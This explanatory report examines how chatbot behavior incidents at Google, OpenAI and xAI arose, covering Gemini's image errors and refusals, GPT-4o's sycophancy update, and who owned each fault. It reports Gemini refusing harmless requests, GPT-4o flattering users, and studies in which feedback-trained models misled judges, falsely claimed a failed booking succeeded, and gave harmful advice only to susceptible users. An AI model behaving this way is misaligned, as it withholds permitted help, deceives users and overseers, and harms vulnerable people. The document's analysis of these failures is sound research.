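# Model behavior incidents and the ownership gap between safety and product teams

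## What shapes a chatbot's behavior, and which teams control it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok consists of a large language model, which is a program that has learned to continue text, and an app through which people talk to it. Its model behavior is how it answers, including its tone, its honesty, what it refuses and how it treats contested subjects. This is different from its capability, which is what the model can do, such as writing working code. An update can make a model better at mathematics but make its behavior worse.

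Between February 2024 and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI (the company Elon Musk founded, which makes Grok) each released or altered a chatbot and then had to apologize for or explain its behavior. Several teams at such a company can change how its chatbot answers. They work at different stages with different tools, and their managers want different things from them.

### How an answer takes shape

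A single question can show what each stage does. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mentions a user who mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. A sensible friend would say no, or at least ask who the customers would be.

The company begins with pre-training, running a huge quantity of text through the model, which learns to predict each word fragment from the ones before it. The model picks up what cafes and cereal are, and something about why restaurants fail, but it is not yet an assistant. A raw model might respond to the cafe question with another question, or with a forum thread full of jokes, because that kind of text often follows such questions on the internet.

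Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or of their interests.) Engineers first train the model on example answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals give each answer a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

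The weights on those signals matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers rate answers for soundness and for user approval and combine the ratings like this:

score = (weight on soundness × soundness) + (weight on approval × approval)

A frank reply about the cafe earns 0.9 for soundness and 0.4 for approval, while a gushing reply earns 0.3 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7 on soundness and 0.3 on approval, the frank reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.45. If the weights are swapped, the gushing reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55, even though nobody decided that the chatbot should flatter people. Real training uses more signals and combines them in more complicated ways, so the outcome is harder to foresee. Companies also repeat this process often. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in roughly the year after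 its launch in May 2024.

When the user sends the question, the app puts a system prompt in front of it, which is a set of standing written instructions that the model reads first. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains in *System prompts* that this text supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually. Adding one line that tells the model to name the main weakness of any business plan could change the cafe answer for everyone the same day, without any training, and a careless line would spread just as fast. OpenAI took advantage of this speed in April 2025, when it edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night and only began replacing the model itself on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

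The system prompt belongs to the product layer, which is everything a company adds to a model to make an app. Memory may add that the user has just quit a job to open a cafe. The user's own settings may ask for blunt answers or kind ones. A filter may block the reply, and some apps rewrite a request before it reaches the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec covers the model but not the entire product, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement.

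The same model can therefore behave differently in different places. Anthropic's updates to Claude's system prompt do not apply to its API, which developers use to build their own software on the model. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) describes Google's Gemini app as a product separate from the company's underlying models, with an image feature that Google built on a model called Imagen 2. A bad answer in an app is not enough to identify the layer that produced it.

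### The teams, and what counts as success for each

Research groups usually control the training stages. OpenAI's Post Training team improves models after pre-training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* (2025). Test scores are a large part of how such work is judged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI narrowed its candidate versions of GPT-4o to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

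Product teams control the app and its features, and they monitor how much people use it. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared whether a demonstration impressed people and saw no reason to count visits. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and a memo Turley circulated that October included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure, saying people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

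A model behavior team, if the company has one, is responsible for tone and character along with policy staff, who help write the rules. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had roughly 14 researchers in August 2025, according to TechCrunch. It is unclear what metric such a team would report to leadership. OpenAI concedes that judging how a model feels in use involves "judgment and taste", which may make the team's case harder to argue when other teams present data.

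Safety teams look for serious harm, and at OpenAI some of their tests can hold up a launch. In May 2025, the company wrote that those tests focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI still distinguished its traditional safety pipeline, which deals with harms and mitigations, from a newer set of tests that also covers personality and tone. The person with the cereal cafe is not malicious, so there would be no reason to include the cafe in a safety test of the older kind.

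Once a chatbot is live, trust and safety investigators and moderators look for people abusing it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Grok also posts answers publicly on X, the social network that Musk owns, so a bad answer there may be a problem for both the platform's moderators and xAI's engineers.

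Outsiders know OpenAI's arrangement best, and Google and xAI may well divide the work differently. OpenAI's own division of work also keeps changing. In August 2025, its chief research officer told staff that the Model Behavior team would join the Post Training team. Wired reported that OpenAI decided in July 2026 to put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* also covers this change.

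### Tests before a launch

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of test questions that a company runs on a model before users see it. For the cafe, engineers might collect fifty bad business ideas and have a grader, a person or another model, check whether each answer names the main drawback. Answers vary from run to run, so passing once is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a system that succeeds on a task three times in four, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding in all of three attempts. The larger weakness is that a test covers only what somebody thought to ask. Anthropic warns that automated evaluations can create false confidence when they do not match real use.

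In an A/B test, a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of the rest. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Unlike offline tests, A/B tests show how real people react when they ask their own questions. But it is hard to tell from these figures why people prefer a version. A user may be pleased to hear that a cereal cafe "has potential" whether or not the advice is sound.

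In hands-on review, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", staff talk to a model before launch and judge it by feel. Anthropic notes that people reading conversations can catch subtle faults that automated tests miss, though they get tired, judge differently from one another and cannot read very much. In red teaming, testers inside or outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior. This works better for finding out whether a model will help someone build a weapon than whether it flatters people, since users can be flattered without trying to provoke anything.

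Whether a test or judgment affects a launch depends on whether it is launch-blocking, meaning that failing it stops the release. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safety evaluations were launch-blocking, but that it had used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress. So a company can measure a fault carefully and still have no rule that requires anyone to act on the results.

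### What it means to own a behavior

Ownership is easier to assess as three questions: who made the change, who could have stopped it, and who answered for it afterwards. Suppose an engineer in post-training gives user approval more weight, and the chatbot starts praising bad business ideas, such as a soggy cereal cafe. The engineer made the change. The safety team could have stopped the launch, but it tests for dangerous answers, not excessive praise. A model behavior researcher noticed the praise but could only advise. An executive who knew nothing about it answered for it by signing the apology.

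That imaginary company has an ownership gap, because no team was both responsible for preventing the fault and had the authority to stop it before release. The researcher was responsible for preventing it, but the authority to stop it belonged to the safety team. Hiring more people into either team would not help much.

A bad launch does not prove that an ownership gap existed. If one team had both the task and a veto, looked at the flattering answers and let them through, it made a poor decision, and the company needs better evidence or judgment more than new rules about who decides. The case is harder to classify when a reviewer has a formal veto but colleagues can change the live system without review. Whether that counts as a gap depends on whether "empowered" means having the right to stop a change or the practical means to stop it. The practical meaning seems more useful, because users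 interact with the chatbot that is actually running.

### The cases

Google, OpenAI and xAI had five episodes between them. Raghavan and OpenAI give the dates for Gemini and GPT-4o. The details of Grok's February and May episodes come from TechCrunch's report *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) and from the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison discussed Grok's July episode on his blog that month.

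| When | Chatbot | What users saw | What the company did first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini (Google) | Inaccurate or offensive images of people, and refusals of harmless requests | Paused images of people; apologized on February 23 |
| February 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Answers that left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump | Reversed the change after users pointed it out |
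| April 24–28, 2025 | ChatGPT with an updated GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Heavy flattery, and validation of doubts, anger and impulsive plans | Edited the system prompt, then began a rollback to an earlier version |
| May 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Replies that kept turning to "white genocide" in South Africa | Promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor its answers around the clock |
| July 2025 | Grok (xAI) | Antisemitic posts | Said it was removing the posts and restricting Grok's output; published an explanation days later |

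Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) dates Grok's first episode to February 2024, which conflicts with the table, but press reports from May 2025 place it in February 2025.

### How far to trust each kind of source

A company's own account is the only source for much of what happens inside training. It is most credible where it embarrasses the company, as when OpenAI wrote that releasing the April update "was the wrong call". Such accounts reveal little about who was responsible. Raghavan, a senior vice president, signed Google's apology but wrote "we" throughout. OpenAI's post carries only the company's name and refers to "expert testers" without identifying a team or a manager. Omissions are harder to notice than vagueness, and the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that OpenAI left open whether it had used other training techniques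 or also changed the system prompt.

Reporters can fill in some of this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The anonymous sources may have grievances, those with approval may be defending the company's position, and probably none of them saw the whole company. It helps that the article often gives the number of sources for a claim, crediting some claims to four employees, others to three and one to a single member of Model Behavior.

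Sometimes the press and the company disagree. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team, which works on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Readers outside the company can do little more in such a dispute than keep track of who claims what.

Published system prompts are better evidence, but what companies publish is incomplete. In July 2025 Willison traced a new instruction for Grok, that its answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, to a specific entry in xAI's public record on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can check the wording. The same month, Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the published history, which the company was updating by hand. Anthropic publishes one version of Claude's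 core prompt and acknowledges that other chats use different ones. As of July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts for the most advanced systems of Google and OpenAI.

Court filings are the remaining kind of source. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT, had sued that August. A complaint contains allegations that the company may contest and that no court has yet tested. It may quote internal messages that outsiders would otherwise never see, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which ones. Lawsuits can also lead companies to admit problems. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations.

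## Deciding what the model should do, and Google's error with images of people

Before a company can train or test a behavior, somebody has to decide what the behavior should be, and that decision is a specification. It may be a public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, or an internal policy, but often it is only an engineer's unwritten idea of a good answer. An unwritten specification still matters, because engineers pick training examples and test questions that fit it. Every specification leaves some cases out, and in those cases the model still answers, following either a rule meant for another case or patterns it learned from its training data.

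Short image prompts leave out many details. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* gives the example "Generate a banana", which many different pictures would satisfy. If a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog without giving the person's age, sex or skin color, the image model defaults to whatever was common in its training data unless it has further guidance. John Herrman of New York magazine, whom Casey Newton quotes in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, recalled that an early version of Midjourney tended to answer the prompt "woman" with a pouting, slightly sexualized portrait of a white person. A company that dislikes this default has to choose another, and Google chose to show a range of people.

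### Three weeks in February

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then named Bard, at the start of February 2024. On February 8, the company renamed the chatbot Gemini and began selling a $20-a-month version with a more powerful language model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Imagen 2 generated the pictures, but Google tuned the feature inside the app.

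Raghavan described the aims of that tuning in his apology. Google wanted to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, which had caused trouble for earlier image generators. It also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide, so a request for football players should return people of more than one ethnicity. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should return exactly that. This specification is sensible and includes the exceptions that mattered. But Raghavan set it out after the failure, and he did not say whether anyone at Google had written the exceptions down before the launch.

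On Wednesday, February 21, complaints about Gemini's images of people spread quickly on X. Users posted pictures it had generated of the US Founding Fathers as people of color. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* lists Viking warriors and German soldiers of the Second World War among the other failures. Some users could not get a picture of a white person. Google's communications team replied that showing a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark" here. Google paused the feature the next morning, about three weeks after launching it (Morris 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

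Raghavan gave two causes on February 23. The tuning that made Gemini show a range of people had not accounted for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called this a partial explanation. Raghavan's explanation does not describe how the tuning worked.

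### How an app can add diversity to a prompt

An image app can show a range of people by changing the user's request before the image model receives it. The app has a language model expand the prompt, the image model draws the longer version, and the user sees only the pictures. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team and later became chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, gave the Washington Post an example for a report that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). An app might turn "portrait of a chef" into "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". It could choose the added terms at random, and add several at once.

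When this goes wrong, the image model may have drawn an accurate picture of a request that the user never made, so testing Imagen 2 on its own would not reveal the fault.

Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that OpenAI had already introduced the technique in July 2022, after critics noticed that its image generator DALL-E 2 usually drew CEOs as white men and drew Black men when asked for an "angry man". OpenAI's system added words such as "Black" or "female" to prompts without showing them to the user. The first results were sometimes awkward, and OpenAI refined the instructions over time. ChatGPT later rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 as well, and The Decoder notes that a request for a typical American would then produce white, Asian and Black people. Ars Technica's tests in December 2023 suggested that Meta's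 image generator was doing something similar, and users later criticized it too for producing racially diverse Founding Fathers.

There are good reasons to rewrite prompts. Platformer points out that a chatbot often does not know who is using it or whom the user expects to see, so showing several different pictures makes it more likely that one will suit the user. Rewriting also offsets skewed training data without the expense of collecting better data.

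The evidence that Gemini did this is strong but indirect. Platformer states it as a fact, while Ars Technica wrote only that Google's system "seems to do something similar", and The Decoder that Google "appears" to. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any*, a commentary in a conservative outlet, reports that an engineer asked Gemini for a portrait of leprechauns and then asked whether it had added anything to the prompt. After some prodding, Gemini replied that it had added words such as "diverse", or specific ethnicities and genders. A chatbot can invent a plausible story about its own workings, so this would be weak evidence alone, although Ars Technica thought a similar account fitted what is known about system prompts. Google declined to answer the Post's questions, and Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean anything from retraining a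 model to editing a line of instructions.

Mitchell also suggested that Google might have left the user's prompt unchanged and given priority to pictures of people with darker skin when choosing which ones to display. Prompt rewriting is the more probable cause of the historical errors, because without it Imagen 2 would have had to draw an Asian soldier in a Nazi-like uniform from a plain request for a German soldier, which seems unlikely. But rewriting doesn't explain the refusals, since adding "South Asian" to a request for a white veterinarian should produce a confused picture, not a lecture or no picture at all.

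### Testing the rule on a grid of prompts

Raghavan's description is detailed enough to build a small test. It separates generic prompts, which don't say what kind of person to show, from specified prompts, which do, and historical prompts, where the setting limits who could plausibly appear. Suppose the app makes four pictures per request and adds a randomly chosen ethnic term to the prompt for each one.

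| Kind of prompt | Example | A good set of four pictures | Effect of the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Someone walking a dog | Different kinds of people | Helps |
| Specified | A white veterinarian with a dog | The person the user described | May contradict the user |
| Historical | A German soldier in 1943 | People who fit the time and place | Usually wrong |

In an example with invented numbers, the app picks one of five equally likely terms for each picture, one of the terms is "white", and the image model always follows the term. A generic prompt passes if the four people are not all of one ethnicity. The chance that they are all the same is 5 × (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 125, so generic prompts pass 99.2% of the time. A historical prompt about German soldiers passes only if all four pictures get the term "white". The chance of that is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625 (0.16%).

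Engineers who tested this rule on 200 generic prompts would get a score of about 99% and conclude, correctly for those prompts, that it worked. If someone added ten historical prompts and nearly all of them failed, the overall score would fall only to about 94.5%, which still looks good. To catch this failure, the company would have to score each kind of prompt separately and block the launch if any kind scored too low.

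When a user's prompt already names an ethnicity, the result depends on whether the app still adds a term of its own. If the app leaves the prompt alone, the white veterinarian comes out correctly every time. If it adds a term anyway, the image model receives two contradictory instructions and the result is hard to predict.

The refusals need a different test, with pairs of prompts that differ only in ethnicity. Engineers would ask for a Black teacher and a white teacher twenty times each and compare how often Gemini refused. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, collects users' examples of unequal treatment. In one, Gemini refused to draw a white drill rapper because it said the music came from specific communities, but readily drew a female one holding a gun. The essay argues that Raghavan's explanation was disingenuous because it did not account for how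 the refusals arose or how Google could have been unaware of them. The criticism seems right about the explanation, since excess caution would explain why Gemini refused harmless prompts but not why it mostly refused requests for white people.

Raghavan said the model became more cautious "over time" but did not say when or why. If its caution grew as engineers made successive changes, a version that passed a test early in development could have failed it by launch, and only repeating the test after each change would have caught the problem.

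To add the missing exception, Ars Technica suggested, Google could instruct the app not to insert diversity when a prompt concerns a historical subject. This is harder than it may appear, because someone has to decide what counts as historical. A user might want the Founding Fathers as the cast of the musical *Hamilton*, which used mostly actors of color, and "a pope" could mean a real one from the Renaissance or a character in a novel about the future. Mitchell's answer, as *The Gemini Incident Continues* summarizes it, is to work out what the user intends and honor that, with a default for requests that leave the matter open. The essay finds this reasonable but notes that people will disagree about the default. So a specification has to settle what the model should do when it can't tell what the user wants, for instance whether it should ask.

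### Who owned the fault

The apology placed the fault in the Gemini app. If the fault was only there, the people who built the app are responsible, and the researchers who made Imagen 2 can say that their model drew what the prompts described. But Raghavan blamed the refusals on "the model", which had become too cautious. He did not say which model he meant or who had changed it. It could have been the language model that interpreted users' requests, in which case the researchers who trained it may share the responsibility.

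Public sources identify a few people connected to the product. Raghavan was senior vice president for knowledge and information, a group whose products include Search and Ads, according to a later Google memo, *The AI opportunity*. Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, wrote on February 21 that Google designed its image generation to reflect its global user base, would continue to do so for open-ended prompts, and would "further tune" for historical ones. Quartz later identified Sissie Hsiao as general manager of the Gemini app. None of these sources shows who wrote the tuning rule, tested it or approved the launch.

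Google cofounder Sergey Brin described the error more bluntly than the company had in its apology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, quotes him telling an audience in San Francisco that the company "definitely messed up" and that the cause was "mostly due to not thorough testing". His explanation fits two different failures. Google may have had testers responsible for historical prompts who did the work badly, or it may have given no one that task. Only the second would be an ownership gap. Brin did not say which he meant, and he may not have known, since he was a cofounder drawn back in by his interest in AI.

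Google did have a team whose job sounds close to this one. Jen Gennai founded its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, and Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice who worked with product teams to check that outputs matched the company's commitments, including fairness. In January 2024 WIRED reported that Google was splitting up the team. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a catalogue entry on that report from the Canadian research center We Count, says that Gennai had left that month and that the team's future was uncertain. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* adds that Google moved 90% of the staff to its trust and safety team, within the global affairs division. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that Gennai left and that Google was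 reorganizing the team.

The image feature launched within weeks of the split, which suggests a link, but no source shows that the split caused the failure, or even that the Responsible Innovation team reviewed the feature. The tuning probably took place before the launch month, when the team may still have been intact. If the reviewers approved the feature, the later split made no difference to the result. If they objected and the product team went ahead, the problem was the reviewers' lack of authority, which may have existed long before January. The split would matter most if it interrupted a review or led Google to skip one.

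According to a press release that Public (2024) distributed on March 2, a congressional committee wanted to interview both Krawczyk, from the product side, and Gennai, from the review side. The committee also requested documents on the inputs and content moderation for Gemini's images. It was investigating whether the government had pressured Google into censorship, so its interest in Gennai is not evidence that she worked on the feature.

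### Culture, haste or neglected expertise

Many critics blamed Google's politics. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called for chief executive Sundar Pichai to resign over the culture he thought the failure had exposed. The pattern of refusals is the best evidence for this view, particularly because it extended to text. *The Gemini Incident Continues* reports that Gemini would write arguments against having children but tended to avoid writing arguments for it, though Google had changed many such answers by the time the essay's author tried to reproduce them. A clumsy rule for rewriting image prompts could not have produced these text answers. Brin conceded that the company did not know why the model "leans left in many cases".

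Brin also said that the lean was unintentional and that a thorough tester would find similar answers in ChatGPT and Grok. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the history of image generators supports part of his point. OpenAI and Meta both added diversity to prompts and got awkward results, so the practice does not depend on a culture peculiar to Google. It is hard to see what political aim a picture of a Black Nazi soldier would serve. Ars Technica cites The Verge's observation that some of the pictures in effect erased the history of racial and sexual discrimination, which a progressive team would be very unlikely to want.

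Politics may still have influenced which mistake the company feared more. In her 2024 article for Time, Mitchell wrote that a bias toward white people was an easily foreseeable public relations disaster for Google, which remembered the "Gorilla Incident", when its photo service labeled Black people as gorillas. The opposite error was less familiar. A reader commenting on *The Gemini Incident Continues* went further, arguing that complaints of some kind were inevitable and that Google preferred complaints about "wokeness", which would pass, to complaints about bias, which might lead to regulation. This is speculation, and it assumes the outrage would cost Google little. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a $90 billion selloff in shares of Google's parent company, though the essay put the fall over five days at only 1.5%.

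The explanation that Google rushed has more direct support from people who have done similar work. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that accurate depictions of both past and present were achievable but would take a lot of work, and guessed that Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available". Quartz reported that Google had given a team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, and quoted Hsiao as saying that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". That deadline was for the original chatbot, about a year before the image feature, so it is evidence of general pressure at Google but not of specific conditions in February 2024.

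Haste is also an incomplete explanation. It might explain why Google launched with an imperfect fix, but it doesn't explain why Google seems not to have noticed the problem. Handling every historical prompt well may take months, but users on X showed that an afternoon is enough to find out that Gemini handles them badly. Even a rushed team could have tested "medieval British king", and OpenAI's public experience with the same technique was more than a year old.

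Mitchell argued that Gemini's developers had probably recognized the risk that the system would show too many white people and built something to counter it, but that they had not worked through other foreseeable uses, such as historical pictures. She wrote that people trained in social science and human-computer interaction are good at anticipating such uses, but that technology companies tend to give them less power than engineers. She said she was guessing that Google had not empowered such people in Gemini's case.

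Mitchell has both expertise and a grievance against Google. She says Google forced her out after she co-wrote a critical paper on large language models, while Google says it fired her for violating its code of conduct, according to Time's profile of her. Others have made related complaints. In 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics research staff. A year later Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team, told Tech Brew that this "definitely hasn't happened" (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022). Marian Croak, the executive who had made the promise, answered that Google was still expanding its teams. This dispute was about researchers, not Gennai's reviewers, so it bears only on how Google treated ethics work in general.

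Google's stated procedure offers some indirect support for Mitchell. In a company statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, Tulsee Doshi wrote that developers should first identify and document potential harms, then address them with suitable datasets, classifiers and filters. Mitchell would have them start with how people will use the product. Developers listing the harms of an image generator would write down stereotypes, sexual images and pictures of real people, much as Raghavan did, but might never think of a picture of a medieval king. They would probably think of school projects and history lessons early on if they listed its uses instead.

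Among these explanations, the neglect of foreseeable uses fits the historical errors best, and haste may have made it worse. The cause of the uneven refusals is less clear. Political assumptions may explain them, perhaps through the examples or ratings used to train the model. *The Gemini Incident Continues* objects that competent specialists would have helped only if Google had wanted to honor users' requests. Raghavan says Google did want to. A specification dated before the launch, or the reviewers' comments on it, would be much better evidence of that than an apology.

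## Changing the training, and how GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update of April 24 and 25, 2025 flattered users. A missing rule therefore doesn't explain this failure, though it may explain part of Google's. The problem arose during training, where a written rule has an effect only if the examples and scores reflect it.

### One model from many changes

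OpenAI repeats post-training for every GPT-4o update, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. Its staff often work on many small adjustments to this process at once. They test each one separately, combine them into a single updated model, and evaluate that model for launch.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had a reasonable case for using it, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

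OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably amplified the shift. The company called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It did not say what the primary signal measured, how much weight the ratings got, or whether anyone had run the direct test of retraining the model without the ratings to see if the flattery disappeared.

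Memory's role is even less certain. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Willison, who was already suspicious of the feature, concluded that it might be part of the problem, though not definitely the cause.

Willison was also surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, from earlier the same week, presents the ratings as a normal part of teaching models to apply the Model Spec. Both accounts could be true if earlier updates used the ratings differently, perhaps to select training examples, and the April update turned them into a separate score.

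In that first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This addresses a weakness of short-term feedback, since someone who asks about a soggy cereal cafe rates the answer within seconds, long before the cafe opens or fails. But some users would be happy for months with a chatbot that agrees with them, so a measure of long-term satisfaction could reward flattery too.

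### How a minority of the weight can decide the answer

OpenAI has not published its reward formula. A simple version with two signals is enough to show the problem:

combined reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user-feedback score

Here w is the share of the weight given to user feedback. In an invented example, a candid answer about the cafe gets a primary score of 0.8 and a user-feedback score of 0.5, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The combined reward is 0.8 − 0.3w for the candid answer and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one, so the two are equal when w is one third. If w is 0.3, the candid answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, although the primary signal still has most of the weight.

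Under this formula, a company can also weaken its primary signal without changing the signal itself, because any weight given to user feedback reduces the primary signal's share.

Now suppose two groups each make a change. The first adds the thumbs signal with w at 0.25. The second refreshes the data behind the primary signal, which as a side effect slightly raises the primary score of warm answers, so the flattering answer gets 0.7 instead of 0.6. These numbers are also invented.

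| Version of the reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.800 | 0.600 | Candid |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.725 | 0.675 | Candid |
| Refreshed primary signal only | 0.800 | 0.700 | Candid |
| Both changes | 0.725 | 0.750 | Flattering |

Both groups tested their changes honestly, and both changes passed. The first group had picked a weight between one fifth and one third, which was below the tipping point until the refreshed primary signal lowered it from one third to one fifth. The group's test result was correct for the old primary signal, which the merged model no longer used.

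A lead of 0.025 may look too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. In their formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β represents how hard training pushes toward high rewards. If there are only two possible answers, this becomes:

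odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(β × (flattering reward − candid reward))

Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time before reinforcement learning (odds of 1 to 4) and β is 40. With the thumbs signal alone, the flattering answer trails by 0.05, the odds shrink by a factor of e², and the rate falls to about 3%. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.025, the odds grow by a factor of e, and the rate rises to about 40%. In this imaginary model, each change alone reduces flattery from its starting rate, but the two together can double it.

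Real training only approximates this formula, and a real model chooses among far more than two answers. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong pressure the average reward of flattering answers can be a poor guide, since rare ones with extremely high scores can increase flattery. They also find that the effect nearly vanishes when the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer whatever the user believes.

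### Experiments that reward approval

Researchers had studied this risk well before April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, in which people had chosen the better answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Truthfulness made an answer more likely to be chosen, and agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. When the researchers optimized answers against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. People's preferences seem to push a model toward flattery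 only mildly, which fits OpenAI's claim that another signal had contained it.

Training on approval can also reward answers for being convincing rather than correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid 45 people to judge the results, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training raised the judges' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three setups, but the answers were barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one setup of the question task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The time limits probably made the judges easier to fool, but ChatGPT users may well spend less than three minutes deciding whether to click thumbs up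 or thumbs down.

The experiment most similar to OpenAI's new signal was published five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. The model had already been safety-trained, but within a few rounds it began to encourage drug use and theft in therapy conversations. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when its booking tool failed, because the user could not see the error and gave a better rating.

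In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and gave them harmful advice, while it treated everyone else properly. This behavior would barely affect an average over all users.

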